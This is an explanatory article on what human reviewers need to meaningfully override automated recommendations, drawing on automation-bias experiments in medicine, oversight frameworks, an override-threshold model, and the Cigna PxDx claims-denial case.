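# What human reviewers need in order to override automated recommendations

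## What it means to override an automated recommendation

Hospitals, social media companies, employers, lenders and public authorities use software to propose decisions about individual cases. The proposal may be a diagnosis, risk score, warning flag or ranking, and the software may use machine learning or hand-written rules. Often a person must look at the proposal before it takes effect, or can reverse it afterwards. In these cases, the proposal is a recommendation, the person who may accept or change it is a reviewer, and a reviewer's decision that departs from it is an override.

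Laws and company policies rely on human review as a safeguard, expecting the reviewer to catch software's mistakes, including some that its makers did not foresee, before they hurt someone. This works only if the reviewer could have decided otherwise. A reviewer who approves recommendations without a check that could have changed the decision is rubber-stamping, even though the result looks the same on paper as careful agreement. Whether reviewers check carefully or rubber-stamp depends a good deal on how much time they have, what they know apart from the recommendation, which choices are open to them, how their employer measures their work, and what happens to people who disagree.

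### One case in each of three settings

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a patient in an emergency department who has a CT scan of the head. Software analyses the scan, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of acute haemorrhage (fresh bleeding). A radiologist or emergency doctor then reads the images and makes the diagnosis. The doctor would override the software if it gave a low probability and highlighted nothing, but the doctor noticed a thin bright rim at the edge of the brain and reported a bleed. The doctor would also override it if it highlighted a bright spot as suspect, but the doctor recognised a harmless deposit of calcium and reported no bleed. A missed bleed can kill the patient, while a false alarm leads to unnecessary treatment or tests.

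*Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) describes how Facebook's moderation system worked at the time. When users complained about a post, an automated process determined whether to send it to a human moderator, based on the number and kind of complaints, their urgency, any press coverage and whether a complaint came from the police or a judge. The moderator, often a badly paid contract worker, had a few seconds to keep or remove the post, and another algorithm checked the decision for consistency. If, for example, a photograph of a wounded man is flagged as graphic violence, a moderator who recognises it as news reporting and leaves it up has overridden the flag. To do so, they need to know something about the event, and the flag doesn't include that information.

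Gaube and colleagues describe a hiring system in which applicants record video answers to interview questions. One component transcribes the speech. Another, built from the records of 1,000 earlier applicants, scores each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100. A hiring manager uses these scores, which can be sorted into a ranked list, to choose whom to invite. One known weakness is that poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for people whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower the score. A hiring manager who notices this problem with the applicant ranked 60th and invites her anyway has overridden the ranking. One who reads only the top twenty has made them the shortlist and accepted at least forty implied rejections without looking at any of those applicants.

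### Four outcomes and two kinds of error

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or overrides it. That leaves four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation right** | A right decision stands | A right decision is lost |
| **Recommendation wrong** | The error goes through | The reviewer stops the error |

When there are more than two possible answers, a reviewer can reject a wrong recommendation and replace it with another wrong answer, so stopping an error does not always correct it. Judging whether the reviewer was right to accept or override a recommendation also requires knowing the correct answer. A later scan will usually show whether a patient was bleeding, but in hiring the answer may never be known, because the applicants whom the recruiter turned down do not go on to do the job.

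Reviewers land in the lower left cell for several reasons, of which the most studied is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) adopts an older definition, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces errors of commission, where the reviewer follows a wrong recommendation, as when a doctor reports a bleed because the software highlighted a calcium deposit. It also produces errors of omission, where the reviewer misses a problem because the software raised no alert, as when a doctor overlooks the bright rim because nothing was highlighted. The absence of an alert also counts as a recommendation, because it implies that there is nothing to find.

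A reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation may have looked hard and made the same mistake they would have made alone, so measuring automation bias requires a comparison with people who work without the software. Lyell and colleagues made that comparison with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student prescribed medicines for nine fictional patients in a simulated electronic system, and every scenario included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios the software correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. In others it missed the dangerous medicine and gave a false warning about a safe one, and in the rest it gave no warnings. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally incorrect, and to always check them against a drug reference that was one click away.

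Without alerts, the students missed the dangerous prescription in 49% of scenarios. They missed it in 8% with correct alerts and in 78% with faulty ones. The faulty alerts also led them to withhold the safe medicine in 64% of scenarios, compared with 7% without alerts. The bias is the increase over the rate without alerts, which is 29 percentage points for omission (missing the dangerous prescription) and 57 for commission (withholding the safe medicine). Neither interruptions nor more complicated cases measurably changed the bias.

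Correct alerts also had a large benefit in the same experiment. If both kinds of error count equally and the students would have behaved the same way throughout, the alerts reduce total errors as long as they fail in fewer than about a third of scenarios. Automation bias is therefore a reason to worry about the cases in which software fails, but it doesn't imply that people would do better without the software.

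Automation bias can come from skipping the check, but it can also affect people who look at the evidence. Lyell and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which some people followed wrong advice after looking at all the information they needed to refute it, which researchers describe as "looking but not seeing". Showing reviewers the evidence therefore does not guarantee that they weigh it.

### The mammography experiment of 2023

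*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, May 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category. BI-RADS is the standard scale for classifying findings in breast images, and the category helps doctors decide what happens to the patient next. Beside each image, the radiologists saw a category that they believed came from an AI system. The AI was fake, which let the researchers control when the advice was wrong. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

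| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years in the field. Experience helped, but even this group got fewer than half of the cases with a misleading suggestion right. Dratsch had expected beginners to be affected but called the effect on experts surprising. The inexperienced readers were especially prone to follow suggestions that put an image in too high a category.

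These readers were trained, had the whole image, and could enter a different category at any time. Even so, most of them usually kept the recommended category when it was wrong, which is an uncomfortable result for anyone designing a review process.

The numbers may not carry over to a clinic. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that wrong suggestions were far more frequent in the experiment than in deployed systems, and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong suggestions, but it doesn't estimate how much accuracy routine screening loses. It also compares images with right suggestions to images with wrong ones and includes no unaided reading, so part of the difference may reflect the help that right suggestions gave.

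Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the British National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The unaided readings give a proper baseline for this omission error, but the group was very small and the researchers had stocked the test set with errors. The MASAI trial in Sweden, by contrast, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, with no increase in the cancers that surfaced between screening rounds. AI support can therefore improve readers' overall results even if its errors sometimes mislead them, provided those errors are rare.

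The harm from incorrect advice may not be specific to machines either. In another experiment Sánchez reports, the same incorrect advice lowered physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

### Override as an ability

The Dratsch readers show why it is not enough for a reviewer to be allowed to override. A reviewer can meaningfully override a recommendation if they are able to do so for their own reasons, and probably would if the recommendation were wrong. Those reasons must be about the case, based on something in the image, post or application that the reviewer has looked at and weighed. A person has this ability in a particular job, under particular conditions, and can have it even on a day when they override nothing.

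Being able to override a recommendation takes more than the formal right to do so, which almost every reviewer has. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, describes the belief that operators have the authority to decide as a common mistake about human oversight. It explains that operators may hold back because they fear the consequences if the recommendation later proves correct, or because they feel unqualified to challenge a system that handles specialised data. In both cases, they still have permission to override.

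Being able to override a recommendation is also different from overriding often. In 2017, Durham Constabulary, a police force in the north of England, introduced a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently went along with the tool. The EDPS presents this as a classic case of automation bias. It may have been, but frequent agreement doesn't prove it, because officers who examined every suspect and found the tool to be right would also have agreed with it often. The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the recommendations were wrong.

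A meaningful override can still be wrong. For example, a radiologist may study the image, find a reason to reject the suggestion and turn out to be mistaken. The EDPS, however, reserves the word "meaningful" for involvement that improves the quality of decisions. Better decisions are the ultimate aim of review, but this definition settles in advance a question that needs evidence. If review counts as meaningful only when it improves decisions, nobody can investigate whether giving reviewers more time or authority improves them. Some critics, including Ben Green, doubt that people can review recommendations reliably at all, and that doubt should also be tested.

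### What the reviewer needs, in three accounts

Wagner called systems that include a human only as a rubber stamp "quasi-automation", and found examples in content moderation, partly self-driving cars and police searches of air passengers. In the police case, software used booking records and social media data to estimate which passengers were likely to be criminals, and officers carried out the searches. Officers could in theory ignore a lead. Wagner concluded, partly from conversations with people who knew the practice, that they hardly ever did, in part because police forces used every search, including those that found nothing, to test and calibrate the software. Officers could help adjust the software later, but they had no real choice in the individual case and were still personally liable for the search.

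From these cases Wagner drew seven signs of quasi-automation. The reviewer has little time or few qualifications for the task. They carry heavy legal liability, which suggests that the organisation keeps them to take the blame. They get little support, psychological or otherwise, in work that is often disturbing. They must adapt to a system that should have been built around them. They lack relevant information. Finally, they lack agency, by which Wagner means both having the authority to change the decision and using it regularly. If a reviewer very rarely disagrees with the machine, their agency is probably insufficient.

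Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, started at the other end and asked what a successful overseer must have. They assume that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that a person is effective at it if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that nobody considers.
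- Epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it. The knowledge need not be perfect.
- Self-control, the capacity to choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can destroy it, and so can a task so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions, which is to say that the person wants to do the job properly and has no conflicting interest that stops them.

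According to Sterz and colleagues, people who have causal power, epistemic access and self-control are morally responsible for what happens, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. On this view, employers cannot fairly blame a reviewer who had no usable way to intervene or no way of knowing that something was wrong. Sterz and colleagues also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and leave open how much a given job requires.

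Gaube and colleagues' 2026 framework turns these conditions into steps in a process. To monitor a system, reviewers must have the relevant information available, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the intervention must be feasible. Feasibility includes the effort required and any loss of money or reputation. Some of the agreement with the 2024 account is unsurprising, because Markus Langer and Kevin Baum worked on both papers. But splitting up the knowledge condition is an improvement. The Dratsch readers had the information in the image but failed to notice or interpret it. A recruiter who never scrolls down to rank 60 fails at an earlier step. Training might help the radiologists, but the recruiter needs a different list.

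It is also important to list freedom from penalty as a separate condition, and other writers have independently done so. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes among its design principles that reviewers know they may override a recommendation and that they face no career penalty for doing so.

The accounts largely agree on time, knowledge and authority, but they differ on what an observer can infer from the override rate. Wagner treats regular disagreement with the system as part of agency. Sterz and colleagues don't require it, and neither does the definition of meaningful override as an ability. A lack of regular disagreement is still a sensible warning sign in practice, particularly for a system known to make frequent mistakes. Applied to a very accurate system, though, Wagner's standard would push reviewers to reverse correct decisions. The law has its own tests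 for whether a human was truly involved, and they draw on the same ideas.

### Three awkward reviewers

A reviewer who always agrees with a system that is always right has an override rate of zero. She has too little agency by Wagner's sign, and her involvement is not meaningful by the EDPS definition because there is nothing to improve. Whether she can override the system under the definition used here depends on what she does before she agrees. If she reads each scan and would have noticed a wrong suggestion, she has the ability to override but has had no occasion to use it. A colleague who clicks "approve" without looking has the same record but lacks that ability. Telling the two reviewers apart would require planting an error, which is essentially what Dratsch and colleagues did.

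Reviewers may soon lose the ability to override a system that never fails. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who work with very reliable software have good reason to turn their attention elsewhere, and that a long run without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call learned carelessness. A reviewer who reads every scan in her first month may have stopped doing so by the end of the year.

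A reviewer who overrides at random also shows why the definition needs both of its parts. Suppose he tosses a coin for each case. He has the authority to override and uses it half the time, so he would look independent to anyone who judged him by his override rate. He would even stop half of the wrong recommendations. If he overrode nine cases in ten at random, he would probably override any given wrong recommendation. He still wouldn't meet the definition, because he has no grounds for overriding.

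An override is clearly meaningful when the reviewer redoes every case unaided. He reads the scan or the application from scratch, reaches his own conclusion and compares it with the recommendation. He then has his own reasons for any override, and if he is competent he will catch most errors. But the organisation pays for both the software and all the work it was supposed to save. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Redoing every case is meaningful review as long as there is time for it, but without enough time it probably turns into something else.

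His case also shows a limit of the definition. If he is a worse judge than the software, he will reverse many correct recommendations in good faith. The definition covers only wrong recommendations, the lower row of the table, but whether an override is worth making also depends on the upper row, where the recommendation is right.

### The override threshold

A reviewer is rarely certain that a recommendation is wrong, so they have to decide how sure they should be before overriding it. Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the recommendation is wrong, G the gain from correcting a wrong recommendation, and L the loss from reversing a right one. Let k be the burden that overriding places on the reviewer, which includes the extra clicks, the written justification and the awkward conversation with a supervisor. G, L and k have to be in the same units, which in practice requires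 rough judgement.

Take acceptance as the zero point. If the reviewer overrides, then with probability p they gain G, with probability 1 − p they lose L, and in either event they pay k. The expected value of overriding is therefore

pG − (1 − p)L − k.

Overriding is worthwhile when this is greater than zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p(G + L) > L + k, or

p > (L + k) / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the override threshold. Suppose that correcting a wrong recommendation gains 9 and reversing a right one loses 1, which might be roughly accurate when the danger is a missed bleed and a false alarm means another scan. If overriding has no downside for the reviewer (k = 0), the threshold is 1/10, so a one-in-ten suspicion that the recommendation is wrong is about enough. At k = 4 the threshold rises to 5/10, so the reviewer needs to think the recommendation is more likely wrong than right.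 At k = 9 it reaches 10/10, and overriding brings no net benefit even if the reviewer is certain the recommendation is wrong. The same holds whenever k is at least as large as G.

Suppose a doctor puts the chance of a mistake at 30% and k, the burden of overriding on the doctor, is 4. The override has an expected value to the patient of 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 1 = 2. This is less than the doctor's burden, so the doctor accepts the recommendation. An observer who sees a wrong recommendation accepted might well diagnose automation bias, even though the doctor weighed the evidence properly. A shorter form might change the doctor's decision, but a course on the dangers of trusting computers would not.

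A burden that applies to every override can deter reviewers more than one of the same size that applies only to mistaken overrides. Sterz and colleagues mention reviewers who must file a report after each override and may therefore let a doubtful output stand. The report is required whether or not the override is right, so that burden belongs in k. EDPS describes the fear that the recommendation will prove correct after all, which adds to L because it concerns only mistaken overrides. With G = 9 and L = 1, adding a penalty of 9 to L gives a threshold of 10/19, or about 0.53, while adding it to k rules out overriding altogether.

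The formula also assumes that the reviewer gives full weight to G and L. At k = 4, a reviewer who gives the interests of the patient or applicant only half weight, but feels the full personal burden k, has a threshold of 0.9 instead of 0.5. The fitting intentions that Sterz and colleagues describe therefore matter, because even a small personal burden can stop an indifferent reviewer from overriding when a committed one would.

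The other way to get more and better overrides is to change p. Suppose 2 recommendations in 100 are wrong and the reviewer cannot tell which. Then p is 0.02 for every case, below even the lowest threshold of 0.1, so rubber-stamping all 100 can be rational. If new information narrows the suspicion to ten cases that include both errors, p becomes 0.2 for those ten and zero for the rest. At k = 0 the reviewer now does better to override all ten, gaining 18 and losing 8. At k = 4 the threshold is 0.5, so the reviewer still accepts all ten and the information makes no difference. Time to look and independent information, meaning evidence about the case that does not come from the system's output, help reviewers form a p that is high when the recommendation is wrong and low when it is right. Automation bias keeps p low in the cases where it should rise. Performance measures, reporting duties and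 penalties mostly affect k. Because the decision to override depends on both p and k, improving only one can leave the reviewer's decisions unchanged.

None of this helps if the right answer is not among the options. A moderator who can only keep or remove a post cannot attach a warning to it, and a recruiter cannot invite an applicant whom the screen does not show. Overriding then means replacing one wrong answer with another, and G shrinks towards zero even if the reviewer's suspicion is well founded. Limiting the options can still improve decisions if the right answer is likely to be among them. Sterz and colleagues cite work on systems that offer the reviewer a small set of answers, built to contain the correct one with at least a chosen probability. On certain tasks, people who had to choose from the set decided more accurately. The benefit depends on that guarantee, which a list of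 applicants cut off at the twentieth name does not have.

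## Time to review in clinical work

Even when the right answer is among the options, a reviewer needs time to find it. Sufficient time means enough for a competent reviewer to reach their own view of the case, which usually takes far longer than reading the software's output. A doctor can read a 4% probability of haemorrhage at a glance, but may need several minutes to go through a head scan and notice a thin bright rim at the edge of the brain.

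The patient's condition can also set a deadline. If a patient may be bleeding into the brain and needs a decision before anyone can finish reading the scan properly, the doctor may have to act on the recommendation and complete the reading afterwards. The hospital can't change that deadline, but it does decide how many scans a radiologist must read in a day, and software that saves time gives it a reason to raise that number.

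### How a time saving removes the review

A hypothetical radiologist reads scans for eight hours, or 480 minutes, a day. Without software, she needs six minutes to read a scan and write the report, so she can do 80 a day. The hospital then buys a system that drafts the report. With it, each scan takes five minutes if she reads the images fully before signing, or three if she only confirms the draft.

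With 80 scans, full checks take 400 of her 480 minutes. Suppose the hospital notices the spare time and raises the list to 120. Full checks would now take 600 minutes. If she fully checks x scans at 5 minutes each and confirms the rest at 3 minutes each, then 5x + 3(120 − x) = 480, so x = 60, and she signs the other 60 without looking properly at the images.

Her average is now four minutes a scan, two fewer than before. The drafting saves one of those two minutes, and the other comes from checks she no longer makes. She can fully check at most 96 scans a day. Each additional scan takes up the time she needs for one and a half full checks, so at 160 scans she has no time to check any.

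If the reviewer can't tell in advance which drafts are likely to be wrong, about half of the wrong ones will be among the 60 she only confirms. An average allowance of five minutes per scan works only if she can move time from one scan to another, because a difficult scan may need fifteen minutes and an easy one two.

### The pathology experiment

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested what happens when clinicians have less time to weigh a recommendation. The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one non-physician member of a pathology team, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. They estimated the tumour cell percentage, the share of cells in a piece of tissue that are cancerous. Pathologists routinely estimate this by eye because genetic tests on a tumour need a sample with enough tumour DNA. If the estimate is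 too high, the laboratory may test an unsuitable sample and miss a mutation.

Each expert first estimated the percentage in 20 image patches without AI help. Two weeks later, they estimated the same 20 with an AI prediction beside each image. The gap was meant to limit how much they remembered. The AI was a real model that was very accurate on about half the patches and often wrong on the rest. In each round, half the patches came with a ten-second countdown.

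Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) explain the choice of ten seconds in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, which analyses the same experiment. They calculated that a person needs about seven seconds just to enter an estimate. After pilot testers found the original limit too short, they raised it to ten seconds, the fastest tester's average time, so most of the experts probably had too little time. The software also blurred the image after three quarters of the countdown, although the experts could still submit an answer after time ran out.

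The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least that share of tumour cells. They counted a case as automation bias if the AI was wrong and the expert, who had been right alone, was wrong with its help. Automation bias occurred in 38 of the 560 estimates that the experts made with AI, or about 7%.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
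|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Right answers that became wrong after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Average reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The countdown did not change how often automation bias occurred. When it did occur, the errors were eight points larger with the countdown, but this difference could easily be chance because there were only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely. The researchers reported no significance test for it.

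The 7% also understates the risk that a wrong prediction poses to an expert who was initially right. It is a share of all the estimates made with AI, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. In 29 other cases, a correct prediction led an expert to replace a wrong answer with a right one. Judged by the 25% line alone, the experts lost more right answers than they gained by changing sides, even though the AI reduced their average error.

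### Weight of advice

The countdown had a clearer effect on reliance. Psychologists often measure reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice. If I is the initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate, then

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I).

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI predicts 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5. It would be 0 if the pathologist stayed at 20% and 1 if they adopted the AI's 40%. A pathologist who reacted against the advice and lowered their estimate to 16% would have a weight of −0.2.

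Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1:

|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|).

This measure also gives 0.5 for the pathologist who settles on 30%. But it doesn't account for the direction of the change, so the pathologist who goes down to 16% gets 4 / (24 + 4), or about 0.14, and appears to have relied on the AI a little.

On this variant, average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant but small difference. In the example, the pathologist would end at 29.6% without the countdown and 30.8% with it. The result was similar in a separate statistical model that does track direction. The weight on the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

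Some of this rise may come from ordinary variation in the experts' estimates rather than from the AI. They made their two estimates two weeks apart, and anyone who repeats an estimate by eye will differ from their earlier answer by a few points. Hurried estimates probably differ more, and the variant counts any difference as reliance on the AI.

Relying more on advice can be useful, but it does harm when the advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) found that AI improved experts' average accuracy. A countdown lowered their accuracy by 1.7 points without AI and 0.5 points with it, but the difference between these drops was not statistically significant. In the 38 cases of automation bias, average reliance was 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it. Experts with more years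 in the field relied on the AI less, which protects them from bad advice but also reduces how much they benefit from good advice.

A countdown on each image differs from the usual time pressure in clinical work. The researchers point out that a pathologist at work is short of time because many specimens are waiting, and can spend longer on some than on others. The experts in the study also had no clinical information about the patients, and knew that nobody's treatment depended on their answers.

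### Why hurry raises reliance in one task and lowers it in another

Earlier experiments on time pressure had conflicting results. Rice and colleagues found in 2008 that hurried people depended more on an automated aid, while Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Rieger and Manzey as evidence that hurried people depend less on such aids.

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. When the automated advice came before the inspection, the shorter time made performance worse, as it did for people working without any aid. When the advice came after the inspection, the shorter time did not measurably worsen performance. These results concern performance, so they are only indirect evidence about reliance, but they suggest that it matters whether advice comes before or after the inspection.

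*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) measured reliance directly. Members of the public treated a series of imaginary sick aliens, using a list of rules to choose a medicine for each one's symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time and an inferior or wrong one otherwise. Some participants saw its recommendation at once, and others only after giving their own answer. Participants under time pressure saw a 60-second timer for each alien, which turned red when it ran out, but they could still answer after that.

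The researchers measured overreliance by counting how often people gave the AI's answer when a better one existed. In their first experiment, 159 people worked both with and without the timer. Among those who saw the recommendation immediately, overreliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second experiment, 316 people worked either only with the timer or only without it. The timer clearly increased overreliance among those who saw the recommendation immediately. With the timer, they also overrelied more than people who had to answer before seeing the recommendation.

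A plausible explanation is that people in a hurry do whatever is quickest. When a recommendation is on the screen from the start, accepting it saves time, but if people have already given their own answer, keeping that answer is quicker, so time pressure reduces their reliance on the recommendation. Swaroop and colleagues describe a similar process in terms of anchoring, in which people start from the first figure or answer they see and adjust away from it. With little time, they stop adjusting sooner and end up closer to where they started.

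How much time people save by relying on advice also depends on the task. They save little if they can judge a suitcase X-ray at a glance, but a great deal if they would otherwise have to read a page of rules. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, summarised by Swaroop and colleagues, people answered first and then saw the advice. Time pressure sometimes raised reliance on the advice and sometimes lowered it, depending on the task and on when the pressure began. This may be because people who rush their own answer trust it less, while people who rush the later step have no time to consider the advice.

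Whether the extra reliance does harm depends on how good the system is. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have alone. Under time pressure, they followed it and did as well as the aid or better. A hospital could therefore improve its average results by hurrying people who use an excellent system, but it would give up their ability to catch the system's mistakes.

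### Insurance claims at Cigna

All of these experiments gave people at least a few seconds to look at the case. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna spent far less time than that. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, which compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses Cigna would cover it for. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, the system marked the claim for denial and sent it to a company doctor to sign.

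According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files, so the average is a little misleading as a measure of time spent on each claim. One said that 50 denials took about ten seconds. Cigna sent the doctors a monthly scorecard of how many claims they had cleared.

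Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours of doctors' time at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each, or about 70 doctors working full time for those two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. The ordinary process could cost a few hundred dollars per denial, so Cigna had found it less expensive to pay claims for cheap tests until PxDx made denying them worthwhile by leaving out the review.

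When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would reject 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. It also expected only about 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test, and Cigna paid the claim.

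Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so no patient went without care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

The speed of the denials doesn't show how many were wrong. A simple list may give the right decision on most claims, and one successful appeal is weak evidence about the other 300,000. ProPublica reported that the chair of a congressional committee, which asked Cigna for documents in May 2023, noted that patients in the company's Medicare Advantage plans won about 80% of their appeals. But those appeals concerned requests for approval before treatment, which PxDx does not handle. Patients had also appealed only about one in five of the denials, and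 people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

Patients sued Cigna in 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them and let another part of the case proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The judge also dismissed the claims of three plaintiffs because PxDx had not processed their bills, Courthouse News reported. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied breaking the law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that the parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026. They had yet to argue whether the case could go ahead as a class action, and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

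### Drug alerts

A doctor who dismisses a drug alert and prescribes the drug anyway has overridden a recommendation against the prescription. This is usually the quickest thing to do, whereas at Cigna the quickest thing was to agree. Prescribing software can produce so many warnings about doses, allergies and interactions that clinicians dismiss most of them, often several at a time and without reading them. Researchers call this alert fatigue.

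In a hypothetical example, two doctors each get 40 warnings in a day, and two of the warnings are about a real danger. Checking a warning properly takes a minute, and dismissing it takes three seconds. One doctor has 40 minutes, so she checks every warning, acts on the two that matter and overrides the other 38, which gives her an override rate of 95%. Her colleague has only a few minutes and dismisses all 40, for an override rate of 100%. He is right about 38 of them but approves both dangerous prescriptions.

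Their override rates are almost the same, and anyone who didn't know how he worked would take his as a sign of independence from the machine. But none of his overrides was meaningful, because he had no grounds for them. Too little time can therefore lead to a very high override rate as well as a very low one.

Lyell and colleagues found that medical students often obeyed false warnings, but the students saw only a few and had reason to trust them. A doctor who has seen hundreds of pointless warnings has good reason to expect the next one to be pointless too, and may stop reading them even with time to spare.

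The hospital can fix this without lengthening the doctor's day. If it can identify and switch off 30 of the pointless warnings, ten remain, and even a busy doctor may find ten minutes to check them. The two dangerous prescriptions are also much easier to find among ten warnings than among 40.

### AI-drafted replies to patients

Many American patients write to their doctors through a secure patient portal, and some clinics now use AI to draft the replies. The doctor can send, edit or replace the draft. According to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, primary care physicians typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages. That leaves an average of about 36 seconds to read each message, find the relevant parts of the patient's record, and write or check a reply.

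A fluent draft is easy to approve when time is short. Medical Economics reported that most physicians in a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) missed serious errors in AI-written drafts. Uncorrected errors go straight to the patient, who may act on them without asking anyone else. Time pressure may be only part of the reason physicians miss these errors, since a draft can read well and still omit something that only the patient's record would reveal.

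Doctors who check AI drafts may save no time. Garcia and colleagues studied 162 clinicians at Stanford who began using the drafts in 2023. Physician's Weekly reported that the clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average, and that the time they spent reading messages and writing replies did not change. Checking and editing drafts may have taken as long as writing replies from scratch, or the clinicians may have ignored so many drafts that any time saved on the rest was too small to detect.

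*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 on AI-drafted messages. In real clinics, few clinicians used the drafts, nearly all drafts needed editing, and measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Researchers commonly measured message length and how much of the draft the clinician had changed, but neither measure shows how long the clinician spent checking the draft.

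Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers compared AI-written replies with real ones and concluded that doctors may spend longer editing the drafts than they would have spent writing. They predicted this from the quality of the drafts and did not measure review time. If they are right, any time a clinic saves by using the drafts will come mainly from doctors who don't correct them.

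### Whether more time would help

Even so, longer reviews may not be better ones. The pathologists abandoned as many right answers without the countdown as with it. In a study of clinical annotation summarised by Swaroop and colleagues, Levy and colleagues found that people spent extra time on cases with wrong recommendations but were still less accurate on them than on cases with right ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because we don't know how accurate those people would have been with less time. The luggage experiments also give some reason for doubt, since people working with the software mostly did worse than the software alone.

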